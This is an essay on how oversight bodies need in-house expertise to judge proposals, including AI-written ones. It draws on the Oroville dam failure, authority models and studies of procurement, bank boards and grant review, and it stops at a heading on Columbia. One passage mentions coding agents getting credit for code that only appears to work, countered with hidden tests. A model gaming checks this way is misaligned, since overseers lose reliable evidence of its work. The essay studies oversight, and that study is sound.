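# How organisational oversight depends on in-house expertise when AI writes the proposals

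## What must an oversight body know in order to judge a proposal?

In organisational oversight, one group decides whether to approve work that another group has prepared. This works only if someone in the approving group can tell good work from bad. A company's directors vote on a plan that managers wrote, a safety regulator accepts or refuses an operator's case for keeping a plant running, and a grant panel chooses among research applications. A council safety group reviews a festival organiser's crowd plan, and a code reviewer reads a colleague's change before it joins the product. The arrangement is old, and newer laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on it to keep AI systems in check.

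A proposal here is any plan, report, design, code change, application or draft decision that someone submits for approval. The oversight body is the person or group with the formal power to approve, amend or reject it. Internal expertise is enough knowledge to judge a proposal on its merits, held by people who work for the oversight body or its organisation and answer to it. A consultant hired for a fortnight may know more than anyone on the staff, but that knowledge isn't internal expertise because the organisation loses access to it when the consultant leaves.

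The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into initiation (someone generates a proposal), ratification (someone chooses which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argued that where managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive partly by separating the people who ratify and monitor decisions from those who initiate and implement them. This protects the owners, but those overseeing decisions may not know enough to judge them. Detailed knowledge is hard to pass from one person to another, and in a complex organisation it is spread among many people. Fama and Jensen therefore expected such organisations to delegate ratification and monitoring, as well as initiation and implementation, to people close enough to the work to understand it.

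### A dam plan from brief to monitoring

In an invented case, a water company in England owns a 1960s dam with a concrete spillway, the chute that carries flood water past the dam. The operations manager asks an AI system for a ten-year maintenance plan and gets back sixty pages. The plan recommends patching the spillway's concrete and delaying a survey of the ground beneath it by five years, which saves £2 million. The board will vote on the plan next month.

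Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, shows how such a plan can go wrong. In February 2017 its main spillway broke up during a release of water. The lake then rose over an emergency spillway that had never carried water, and the hillside below began to wash away. The case summary *Description & Background* puts the evacuation at about 188,000 people and the repairs and recovery at about $1.1 billion. AI had no part in the failure. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), the six specialists who investigated, found no single root cause, but they did find that documents from 2005, 2009 and 2014 all made the same mistake about the rock.

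The first step is specification. Whoever writes the brief for the invented plan must know how this particular dam could fail and which items the company is not free to drop. HSE's *Reservoirs and HSW act*, guidance from the workplace safety regulator, sets out the British rules. An engineer normally inspects a reservoir within ten years of the last inspection, and the owner must carry out any safety measure the engineer recommends as soon as practicable. If the last inspection called for a ground survey, the board has no authority to grant the five-year delay. The brief also affects what the AI system examines. The Forensic Team observed that American dam engineers had long treated spillways as the "little brother" of the dam. A brief that gives spillways too little attention is likely to produce a plan that does the same.

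An AI system drafts from the files the company gives it, so someone has to know which records exist and which are missing. Geologists at Oroville Dam logged deeply weathered rock in their boreholes and included the logs in reports of 1962 and 1964. The final geological report left out those logs and opened by describing the rock as hard, dense and generally massive. Any person or AI system drafting from that opening would have started with an inaccurate description of the hillside.

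Screening, the check that a proposal is complete enough to go forward, takes more than clerical knowledge. Natural Resources Wales' *Appoint a Supervising Engineer* lists what a reservoir's supervising engineer comments on, including safety measures, maintenance, the flood plan, and the frequency and adequacy of monitoring. A clerk can confirm that an AI-written plan has a heading for each, but whether monthly readings are adequate for a cracked chute is an engineering question. A screener who cannot answer it has to know to pass it to someone who can.

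Evaluating a proposal means testing whether its claims hold. In the early to mid-2000s outside groups questioned Oroville's emergency spillway, and in 2005 the dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, concluded in a memorandum that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode". The borehole logs attached to the memorandum showed relatively deep weathering in places. The federal regulator received both and, as far as the Forensic Team could establish, did not notice the conflict. A 2009 study then assumed three to four feet of erodible material, although a table in the same study recorded soil and weathered rock down to 36.5 feet. To catch such conflicts, a reviewer had to open the attachment, be able to read a borehole log and know what fast water does to weathered rock. The team also found heavy workloads at the regulators, so a lack of time may explain the lapse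 as well as a lack of skill.

At the approval step, directors need to know which assumption the £2 million saving depends on, what happens downstream if it is wrong, and who checked it. They do not need to read borehole logs for this. They also need to know enough about the alternatives to describe at least one, because otherwise they are hardly choosing.

Once contractors patch the concrete and monitoring begins, someone must know what a failing plan looks like. Oroville's chute cracked almost immediately after construction, and the flow from its drains was high. Staff first thought this unusual, but they soon came to regard it as normal and kept making repairs. Damage later appeared in new places as well as in old patches. The Forensic Team took this as a sign that the concrete was probably separating over a wide area, but the people maintaining the chute do not seem to have drawn that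 conclusion.

### Producing work and evaluating it

Nobody in this chain has to be able to write the whole plan. Producing a piece of work and evaluating it are different tasks, and which is harder depends on the work. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples across the range. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. It would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people, though anyone can propose one.

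The dam plan contains claims that vary in how hard they are to check. A director with a calculator can check the budget table. To be sure of the flood calculation, an engineer must more or less run it again. The AI system wrote in seconds that "the ground survey can safely wait five years", but checking that claim may require drilling at the site.

Even an easy check catches only certain errors. Wei notes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a large website works, though engineers need years to build one. A layperson would notice pages that fail to load but not a flaw that leaks passwords, which is why software teams want code reviewers who can program.

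Safety judgements are hard to evaluate mainly because much of the argument is not written down. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) describes the work of reviewing a scientific paper, and the description fits a maintenance plan well. A reviewer has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, and recover the assumptions, including those the author never stated. The reviewer then has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the methods suit the problem, and which limitations apply. The author has some picture of how all these parts connect, but prose presents them in sequence, so every reader who wants to verify the argument must work out the connections again.

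In the dam plan, "can safely wait" is true only if the rock under the chute is sound, the patches bond to the old concrete, and no flood exceeds a certain size. The plan may not mention any of these conditions. A careful general reader can check what the plan says, but it takes someone who knows how spillways fail to notice that it leaves out the condition of the rock.

Work done beforehand can make a proposal easier to evaluate. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics problem and a good set of tests for a program. If the water company had already drilled under its spillway and recorded the depth of sound rock, it could check the plan's claim against that record. It would still have needed an expert to decide where to drill, but at an earlier stage.

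### Five conditions of real oversight

An oversight body needs enough knowledge to judge a proposal, but knowledge alone is not sufficient. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs causal power over it or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) ask whether reviewers have expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. For the bodies described here, the two lists can be reduced to competence, information, time, independence and authority, and a body can lack any one of these while having the rest.

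Five good chemists on a grant panel are not competent to judge an application that depends on a statistical method none of them knows, even if they have the full application, a free week, no stake in the result and the final say. They will judge the chemistry and take the statistics on trust. Something similar happened with Oroville's 2009 repairs. The structural engineers who designed and reviewed them had general experience of concrete repair but none with structures that carry water at high speed, and the repairs showed distress relatively soon.

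An oversight body needs information as well as expertise. Even a regulator's best geologist cannot find weathered rock in a summary that omits the borehole logs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that monitoring requires the relevant cues to be available and the overseer to notice them and interpret them correctly. Sending the full file makes the cues available but does not ensure that the overseer will notice them or interpret them correctly.

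A code reviewer who could find a fault given an hour may miss it when forty changes arrive in an afternoon. Tate and Yang held a panel discussion with businesses on generative AI, and they write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that expert reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

A council safety group can have relevant expertise but lack independence, for example when its only specialist in crowd movement works for the official who has already promised the town a festival. If the specialist sees that an exit is too narrow but keeps quiet, that knowledge has no effect on the vote.

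During the emergency at Oroville, the department's dam engineers and geologists understood the danger but lacked the authority to decide what to do. They had gone back to the old records, learned that the rock was poor, and argued strongly against letting water reach the emergency spillway. Operations staff feared flooding in the powerhouse, and executives sided with them. On the evening of 10 February, managers cut the flow down the damaged main spillway from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet per second, while the water threatening the powerhouse was in fact falling. The Forensic Team believed that everyone acted with the best of intentions. The engineers were already right, so training them further would not have changed the outcome.

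Regulators can lack authority too. According to the Environment Agency's *Changes already implemented*, a review of reservoir safety recommended giving the agency, which regulates reservoirs in England, powers to question and challenge engineers' reports and reservoir management plans. A regulator gains little from understanding such reports if it cannot challenge them. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A board can likewise have formal authority to decide but little real authority over the outcome.

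### What changes when AI writes the proposal

Weak proposals and inattentive reviews are older than AI. The Forensic Team found "cut and paste" passages carried from one Oroville review to the next. AI's first effect is to reduce the work needed to produce a document. A plausible report used to take expertise and weeks of labour, and Ma argues that this worked as a rough filter, since few people would put that much effort into something worthless. Tate and Yang write that someone with a generative AI tool can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert reviewer still needs hours. They estimate, from conversations with practitioners rather than measurement, that the creator used to do about 80 per cent of the work on an advanced draft and now does less than 20.

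*VEX-Bench* (2026) measures the cost of a narrower task than judging a proposal, which is fact-checking AI-written misinformation. Articles from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents each to generate and more than 20 cents to check. For more expensive models, checking cost only several times as much as generating. An AI agent did the checking, so the figures leave out human reviewers, whose time costs far more. In the theoretical model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of human verification, and firms under pressure to automate use the output unverified.

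Fluency is also no longer a useful clue to a proposal's quality. Busy overseers have often taken good writing as a sign of good thinking, with some justification. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed that more complex writing generally goes with higher scientific merit. But among manuscripts written with the help of large language models, the AI systems that generate text, more complex prose went with lower ratings from peer reviewers. A director who skims the dam plan and finds it professionally written has learned almost nothing about whether the spillway is well designed.

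When AI makes proposals easier to produce, oversight bodies also receive more of them. According to Ma, filtering keeps working only while the effort of checking each item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the reviewers can supply. A board that read four plans a year carefully may only skim them when it receives forty.

Finally, there may be no human author to question. A director who asks a consulting engineer "why five years and not three?" can learn a lot from the answer, or from the lack of one. Tate and Yang describe employees who prompt AI tools for proposals in fields where they have no expertise, and such an employee cannot defend the number. The AI system may well give a good reply to the same question, but someone then has to check that reply too. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a mathematics project that used AI to find a counterexample.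 Asking the models to criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims of correctness but did not catch every error. The human effort mostly moved from generating arguments to verifying them, which required its own expertise. Computer algebra helped to verify the final result, which was correct, but a proposal about a dam's foundations does not come with a proof that a computer can check.

Overseers themselves can be subject to skill erosion and automation bias. Skill erosion is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, through lack of practice. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when that lawyer stops noticing a strategic omission. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, even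 when contrary evidence is available. The definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people wrongly follow the machine, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Rubber-stamping is approving a proposal without independently judging its merits. It is hard to spot from outside, because a body that approves nearly everything may be receiving excellent proposals. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how often reviewers catch planted errors. The water company could try this by changing one borehole depth in the plan before it goes to the evaluators.

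## Why do overseers approve what they cannot judge?

Approving a plan without understanding it can be an overseer's best choice when the proposer knows more. Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and traced the gap between the two to who holds the information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will usually refrain if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things.

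Recent work applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on everything. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) likewise distinguishes formal authority from effective influence. Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why an overseer who has the power to refuse a proposal might not use that power.

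### The model

A principal holds the formal authority, and an agent looks for projects for the principal. In the invented dam case, the board is the principal and the operations manager is the agent. There are at least three candidate projects, which look alike to both sides at the start. Each would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. Doing nothing brings both zero. Some projects are bad enough that neither side would want to pick one without knowing more about them.

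In the model, the agent and the principal can each put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The agent has probability e of learning the worth of every project, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal likewise learns everything with probability E or nothing at all, at a cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply.

The principal gains B from its own favourite project and, on average, aB from the agent's favourite, where a is congruence, a number above 0 and no higher than 1. In a special case, only two projects are worth considering, one that brings the principal B and one that brings it nothing, and a is the chance that both sides have the same favourite.

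The two sides investigate, the agent makes a recommendation, and the principal decides. An informed principal picks the best project and gets B. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves the recommendation and gets aB on average. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives the principal's expected payoff:

u = EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)

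The middle term covers rubber-stamping. An uninformed principal who receives a recommendation can approve it and expect aB, reject it and get zero, or choose another project blindly and probably do worse than zero. Approving is the best option whenever a is above zero, even if it is only 0.1. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could have rejected the recommendation.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, had students in Zurich play a version of this as a card game. One card paid both players a small, safe sum. Another 35 lay face down, of which one was best for the principal, one was best for the agent and 33 paid nothing. Players could buy a chance of seeing all the cards. Principals who had not seen them followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 per cent of the time. But principals who kept the right to decide bought more information than the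 model predicts, so real overseers may study proposals harder than profit alone would justify. The players also knew that either side's favourite card paid more than the safe one, an assurance that a board approving a maintenance plan does not have.

### A worked example

An informed overseer gets B, while an uninformed one gets eaB on average, so the benefit of being informed is B(1 − ea). The overseer should keep learning about proposals until the effort of becoming slightly more certain matches the added benefit. The benefit of being informed is smaller when the agent is more capable or more congruent.

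Suppose B is 100 and the cost of learning is 50E², a function chosen only for illustration. Aghion and Tirole specify a general shape that makes complete certainty too costly. Here, the marginal cost of learning is 100E and the marginal benefit is 100(1 − ea), so the best E is 1 − ea.

A wrong approval here means that an uninformed principal approves a project that is the agent's favourite but not the principal's. With two projects, the probability of this is (1 − E)e(1 − a).

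| Proposer | e | a | Best E | Overseer's payoff | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 54.5 | 6% |
| Highly capable, same congruence | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.43 | about 66 | about 22% |
| Highly capable, more congruent | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.145 | about 87 | about 8% |

With the moderately capable proposer, the overseer expects to gain 70 points from being informed and 9 from rubber-stamping, and to give up 24.5 to learning. When e rises to 0.95, the overseer studies less and gains about 12 points, but wrong approvals more than triple. An overseer can therefore be right to study less, and be better off on average, while approving more bad proposals. A company that gets better results after it starts using AI to draft plans can't tell from those results whether its reviewers are catching errors.

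Higher congruence reduces wrong approvals to 8 per cent, still more than with the moderately capable proposer. In this example the rate is e²a(1 − a), which is highest when a is one half. An overseer who distrusts the proposer checks closely, and one with a very congruent proposer has few bad proposals to miss. Wrong approvals are most common in between, where the proposer is congruent enough to discourage checking but its interests still often differ from the overseer's.

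### What shifts real authority to the subordinate

Overload is the factor most relevant to bodies that review AI-written work. In Aghion and Tirole's model of overload, the principal has several subordinates, and the cost of learning depends on the principal's total effort across all of them. If the overseer in the second row of the table receives four such proposals instead of one, the best E for each falls from 0.43 to about 0.11, and the share of proposals wrongly approved rises from 22 to 34 per cent. The overseer's total payoff still more than triples, because the overseer profits from four projects.

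Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports something similar in Claude Code, a programming tool whose users can approve commands before it runs them. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the longer plans they see. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is only weak evidence of careless review. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Overload could explain the decline, but so could boredom. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing human approval with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Since the commands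 were clearly dangerous, more training in programming would probably not have helped much.

Urgency favours immediate approval because, in this version of the model, the reviewer investigates after receiving the proposal and the project earns nothing in the meantime. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 10 per cent chance per week of discovering what the project is really worth. Ignoring interest, the reviewer should approve at once if a/(1 − a) is at least that weekly chance multiplied by the project's life in weeks. The longest project that meets this test is 15 weeks if a is 0.6 and 90 weeks if a is 0.9. A ten-year dam plan far exceeds both limits, so the model does not justify a board approving it immediately to save time. Aghion and Tirole add that company directors and external thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

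Adding overseers can weaken oversight. If two overseers split the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to study and hopes that the other will. In the second row of the table, the chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 43 to 32 per cent. A second overseer does help if learning a little takes little effort and learning more takes a great deal.

Paying the subordinate for good results also shifts real authority to the subordinate, who investigates more, while the superior has less reason to check. Finally, a superior may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the superior knows another project would be better but approves the subordinate's choice to keep subordinates motivated. An outsider who only counts approvals could not distinguish the two.

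### Why AI fits the model only partly

Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in an uninformed boss. Subordinates who expect their superior to overrule them have little reason to look for good projects, so they work harder when the superior knows less. In their model, an organisation should therefore somewhat overload the boss, by taking on more subordinates than it could profitably supervise if their behaviour stayed the same. Subordinates can then believe that the boss won't interfere, because the boss doesn't have time.

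An AI system probably needs no such promise. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model and noted that AI has no significant effort costs beyond those of developing it. If the drafting system searches equally hard however closely the board reads, overload reduces the board's control without increasing initiative, so the argument for overload no longer holds.

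The initiative effect may still apply to the employee who uses the AI system. In a model by Athey and colleagues, the AI system works on the principal's side and a human agent looks for whatever it misses. The better the AI system, the less effort the human makes, and the principal may even prefer a less reliable system to keep the human from falling "asleep at the wheel". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a related result by Bastani and Cachon, that under certain payment schemes the cost of sustaining human effort can grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose that checking a document takes effort that a reviewer values at $10 and always catches an error, and that the organisation pays a bonus whenever the final version is correct. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $100 if one AI draft in ten contains an error, and at least $1,000 if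 one in a hundred does. The organisation pays this bonus on every document, since every checked document ends up correct.

Closer checking may also improve what an AI system does, the reverse of the initiative effect. Aghion and Tirole accepted that this happens where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for code that only appears to work. With more verification, the agent diverts less of its capacity to chasing the score. Whoever writes the tests still has to know what the code should do.

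The model also assumes that the overseer knows the congruence, a. Suppose an overseer believes that a is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, and e is 0.95. The overseer chooses an E of 0.145, and wrong approvals come to 32 per cent instead of 22. The payoff falls only from about 66 to 62, so the error is hard to notice from average results. An overseer could correct the estimate by comparing recommendations with what an informed judge would have chosen, but overseers who seldom study proposals rarely make that comparison. Outcomes can also reveal the error, though for a spillway they may take decades.

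Finally, the principal in the model always knows whether she is informed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They usually tested the program or looked at its output, but in about half of the tasks with a hidden fault, none of their checks brought it to light. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Such overseers don't think they are rubber-stamping, so they have no reason to look for the safeguards they might want if they knew they were uninformed.

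### When to reject everything

In the worked example, a wrong approval gives the overseer 0 instead of 100, but a bad dam plan can do actual harm. If a wrong approval causes a loss of L, an uninformed overseer can expect aB − (1 − a)L from approving a recommendation. With B at 100 and L at 200, that is a loss of 20 when a is 0.6 and a gain of 70 when a is 0.9. She should reject every proposal she cannot judge in the first case, but doing so in the second would forgo a good deal of value. The right policy therefore depends on a, the congruence figure, which she may not know.

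Ballyk models a client who doesn't know whether an adviser is a well-trained professional with a duty to the client or someone working for commission. If the expected payoff is high enough, the client can accept every recommendation. Otherwise the client accepts one kind of departure from the status quo and refuses another.

Expertise becomes more valuable when an overseer would otherwise reject everything. Being informed is then worth the full 100, compared with 43 in the second row of the table.

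Aghion and Tirole mention another possibility in a footnote. If one of the projects would do harm and the agent can prove which one, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules that project out. The water company's board could insist on seeing drilling results before agreeing to delay the ground survey. This works only if the overseer's side can verify the evidence. If nobody there can read a borehole log, the board has to take the agent's word for what it shows.

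The threat of rejection can also distort the proposals. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences among projects but ignores what she gains by choosing none. When choosing none is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when another would benefit both sides more. Training an AI system on people's approval of its proposals could have a similar effect.

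Some open-source software projects already reject proposals wholesale. RedMonk, an analyst firm, reports that the drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all code changes that outsiders submit, and that the terminal program Ghostty allows AI-generated ones only from its maintainers or for issues they have already accepted. The note-taking app Joplin explained in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that reviewing a change now takes far longer than making one. These maintainers know their code well, but they lack time, and outside proposals have become less valuable to them. tldraw's *stay away from my trash* questions whether outsiders' code is worth having at all, now that AI tools make writing code easy for people who know the project.

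### When an informed boss helps

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal doesn't need the agent, because she can find the best project herself. Few oversight bodies can do that, but a safety regulator, for example, may be able to find the flaw in a plan it could not have drawn up.

Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, built a model closer to that situation. The agent searches for an idea, and the principal investigates only after the agent finds one. Her investigation may reveal what the idea is worth to each of them, and she then accepts or rejects it. As in the older model, she approves if she learns nothing, because Orzach and Quist assume ideas have positive value on average.

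Suppose half of all ideas are worth 100 to both the boss and the subordinate, and the other half are worth −60 to both. If the boss approves ideas without checking them, an idea is worth 20 to the subordinate on average. If she always finds and rejects the bad ones, the average rises to 50, so the subordinate has more reason to look for ideas. Now suppose the bad half are still worth −60 to the boss but are worth 40 to the subordinate. An unchecked idea is then worth 70 to the subordinate on average and a checked one still only 50, so checking gives the subordinate less reason to look. Orzach and Quist show more generally that a better-informed boss motivates the subordinate to look for ideas if the ones she would reject are, on average, bad for the subordinate too.

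Their real-world example is Apple, where Steve Jobs once demanded 50 versions of a cardboard box, yet designers described his interventions as motivating. They call such a boss a hands-on manager, as opposed to a micromanager, whose staff would rather be left alone. Hands-off managers stay out of decisions and their staff benefit, while absentee managers have staff who want more guidance. The model predicts that no manager would choose to be an absentee.

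This seriously challenges the idea that an organisation benefits from an uninformed overseer. Where staff share the overseer's aims, the organisation loses both good decisions and effort if the overseer is uninformed. Neither model shows how common that situation is. Orzach and Quist offer a theory and an anecdote, and the rules of the Zurich card game built in the conflict over being overruled.

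The motivational benefit is doubtful again when the proposer is an AI. The game engine project Godot (2026) wants its reviewers to teach newcomers who may become maintainers, and objects that large language models can't learn from specific feedback. A reviewer's comments may improve an AI-written plan, but someone has to apply them to the next one. Checking still has value, though. In the example where bad ideas hurt both sides, it raises the boss's expected payoff from 20 to 50, before subtracting the cost of checking, whether the idea came from a person or an AI.

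## What happened when organisations lost their own experts before AI?

In the models above, the modeller chooses the value of an informed overseer. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure that value by comparing agencies, legislatures and banks whose own people differ in competence, experience or resources. Official inquiries into failures add details that are lost in averages, including who knew what and whether anyone listened. None of this evidence involves AI, but it concerns the same situation, in which an organisation's own people have to judge work done by somebody else.

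### What in-house competence is worth

US federal offices buy services and construction from private firms, and some offices get much better results than others. Comparing them directly could mislead, because the most competent offices may take on the hardest contracts. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, addressed this problem by using deaths among certain employees. A death changes an office's competence for reasons unrelated to how hard its contracts are, so any later change in delays or costs is more likely to come from the change in competence. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the effect of making every federal bureau as competent as NASA, which ranked in about the top tenth. Between 2010 and 2015, contract delays would have fallen by 7.2 million days in total, and price renegotiations by $13.5 billion.

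The main weakness is the measure of competence. *Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes*, a 2016 forerunner by Iossa, Decarolis and colleagues, measured the quality of buying offices partly from a survey in which federal employees describe their own workplaces. Perceived cooperation within the unit was the best predictor of good procurement, followed by incentives. But people who work well together can still lack the technical knowledge to judge a proposal. A death may also disrupt an office in ways that have little to do with lost skill.

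State highway departments rely on technical staff to plan roads, invite bids and supervise the contractors who build them. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2023), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed officials and road builders and identified weak capacity in the departments and too little competition among contractors as likely causes of high costs. Their *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of officials and 59 per cent of contractors saw understaffing as a concern. Most of both groups also said that relying on consultants raised costs. One contractor complained that outside inspectors "just show up and ask you if everything is correct", which describes rubber-stamping well, although it is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the matter.

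The stronger evidence comes from California, where Liscow and colleagues linked about 1,700 highway projects to the state engineers in charge. They measured an engineer's quality by pay above what job title and year would predict, since the state's rigid pay scales reward experience and performance. The cost per mile was about 11 per cent lower when the engineer heading the whole project scored one standard deviation higher. The quality of the engineer supervising construction made no clear difference to total cost, though it seemed to reduce overruns. Earlier decisions have fixed most of the cost by the time construction starts, so good supervision can't make up for a poor specification.

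The same researchers found that when an extra 1 per cent of a district's engineers retired, average project costs rose by 4.3 per cent and projects took about 12 days longer. If the same effect held across the whole state, 60 retirements would save $14.4 million in pay and benefits but add about $80 million to construction costs. These estimates don't separate the effect of losing an engineer's knowledge from the effect of leaving the remaining engineers with more work.

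Legislators face the same shortage when they rely on bills that businesses have drafted. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills, and supplies research and expert witnesses for them. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) matched a survey of legislators to an internal ALEC scorecard that credited the group with 231 state enactments in 1995. The median state passed three such bills. The statistical model predicted 14 in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and casework, and about two where they spent the most.

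Records for 1,236 legislators in ten states showed a similar pattern. Those who led no committees, and so had less access to expert staff, were predicted to take 17 per cent of their bills from ALEC, against 7 per cent for those with three or more leadership posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 per cent against 10, and there was no detectable gap among the most liberal. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account well. Legislators who lack the means to study a bill will readily accept it if its authors have similar aims to their own, but will still reject it if its authors want different things.

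Hertel-Fernandez had only one year of data and could not show that giving a legislature more staff would reduce its use of ALEC bills. The study also doesn't show that the bills were bad, or that the legislators who sponsored them misunderstood them, since some may have understood the bills and liked them. But Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate, described fellow progressives sponsoring ALEC bills without realising how the bills might affect workers, and said "we don't know what we don't know".

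*Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks and scored them on 14 points covering education, finance and management. About 21 per cent of the owners' representatives at private banks had worked in US financial markets, compared with under 3 per cent at state-owned banks, whose boards included many politicians and officials. Across the 25 banks with usable figures for losses in 2007 and 2008, one standard deviation more financial experience on a board was associated with losses about 37 per cent lower relative to the bank's assets (46 per cent if the difference in logarithms is read directly as a percentage). General education and management experience showed no significant relationship with losses, so a board of able, well-educated people may still be unable to judge a portfolio of mortgage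 securities.

A chief executive with a risky strategy might prefer directors who ask few questions, so the strategy may have caused both the weak boards and the losses. To account for this, Hau and Thum predicted a board's financial experience from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which the chief executive controls. They still found that less experienced boards were associated with larger losses. But the method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's competence, and state banks may also have taken more risk because their ordinary business earned so little.

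Later research mostly finds the same correlation. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) reviewed studies from many countries and found that most linked competent boards to better bank performance, but accepted that this is not direct evidence of a cause. The results of these studies are more consistent for financial experience than for education. When Hau, Radach and Thum scored German boards again in 2023, scores had risen only slightly, even though a law passed after the crisis requires each board as a whole to have the knowledge its work demands. Boards with little financial experience in 2008 generally still had comparatively little.

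### Expertise against independence

The people who know most about a proposal often have a stake in it. For example, Hau and Thum give a board member credit in their index for having worked in the bank's own trading division, because such a person knows where the risks are. They concede that this experience could also compromise the member's independence, which they had no good way to measure.

Researchers can measure both in grant review. Panels of working scientists score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the scientists best placed to judge an application usually work on something similar. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good applicants get cited more, so a plain comparison would confuse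 closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and cited by the same number of panel members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have similar qualifications to temporary members but more influence.

Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent for each additional permanent member close to the applicant, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have. But panels with a close permanent member were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in that member's area, where the link between quality and funding was over 50 per cent stronger. Li estimated that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of the research that NIH funds by two to three per cent. The published version, Li (2017), says the benefits of expertise only "weakly" outweigh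 the harm from bias.

Li's explanation rests on a simple model, and a worked example shows how much bias a panel can tolerate. Suppose an application's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the panel can get 60 by spending the money elsewhere. Without advice, the panel should reject every application and take the 60, since the average application is only 50. An unbiased reviewer who can see the true quality recommends everything above 60, which raises the panel's average result to 68. If the reviewer personally gains 20 whenever a project in the same field wins, they recommend everything above 40, and the panel averages 66. That is 2 points less than with an unbiased reviewer, but still 6 more than with no advice. If the personal gain is above 40, the applications the reviewer recommends average less than 60, and the panel does better to ignore the advice.

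The panel has to know roughly how biased the reviewer is, much as the overseer in the earlier model has to know the congruence. Li measures quality by citations, and could count them for rejected projects too because most applicants publish the proposed work even if they don't get the grant. But citations may reward well-connected fields as well as good science. They also miss a harm described in a summary by the American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li worries that reviewers' preference for their own subfields may put newcomers off entering science at all.

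### The foam strike on Columbia

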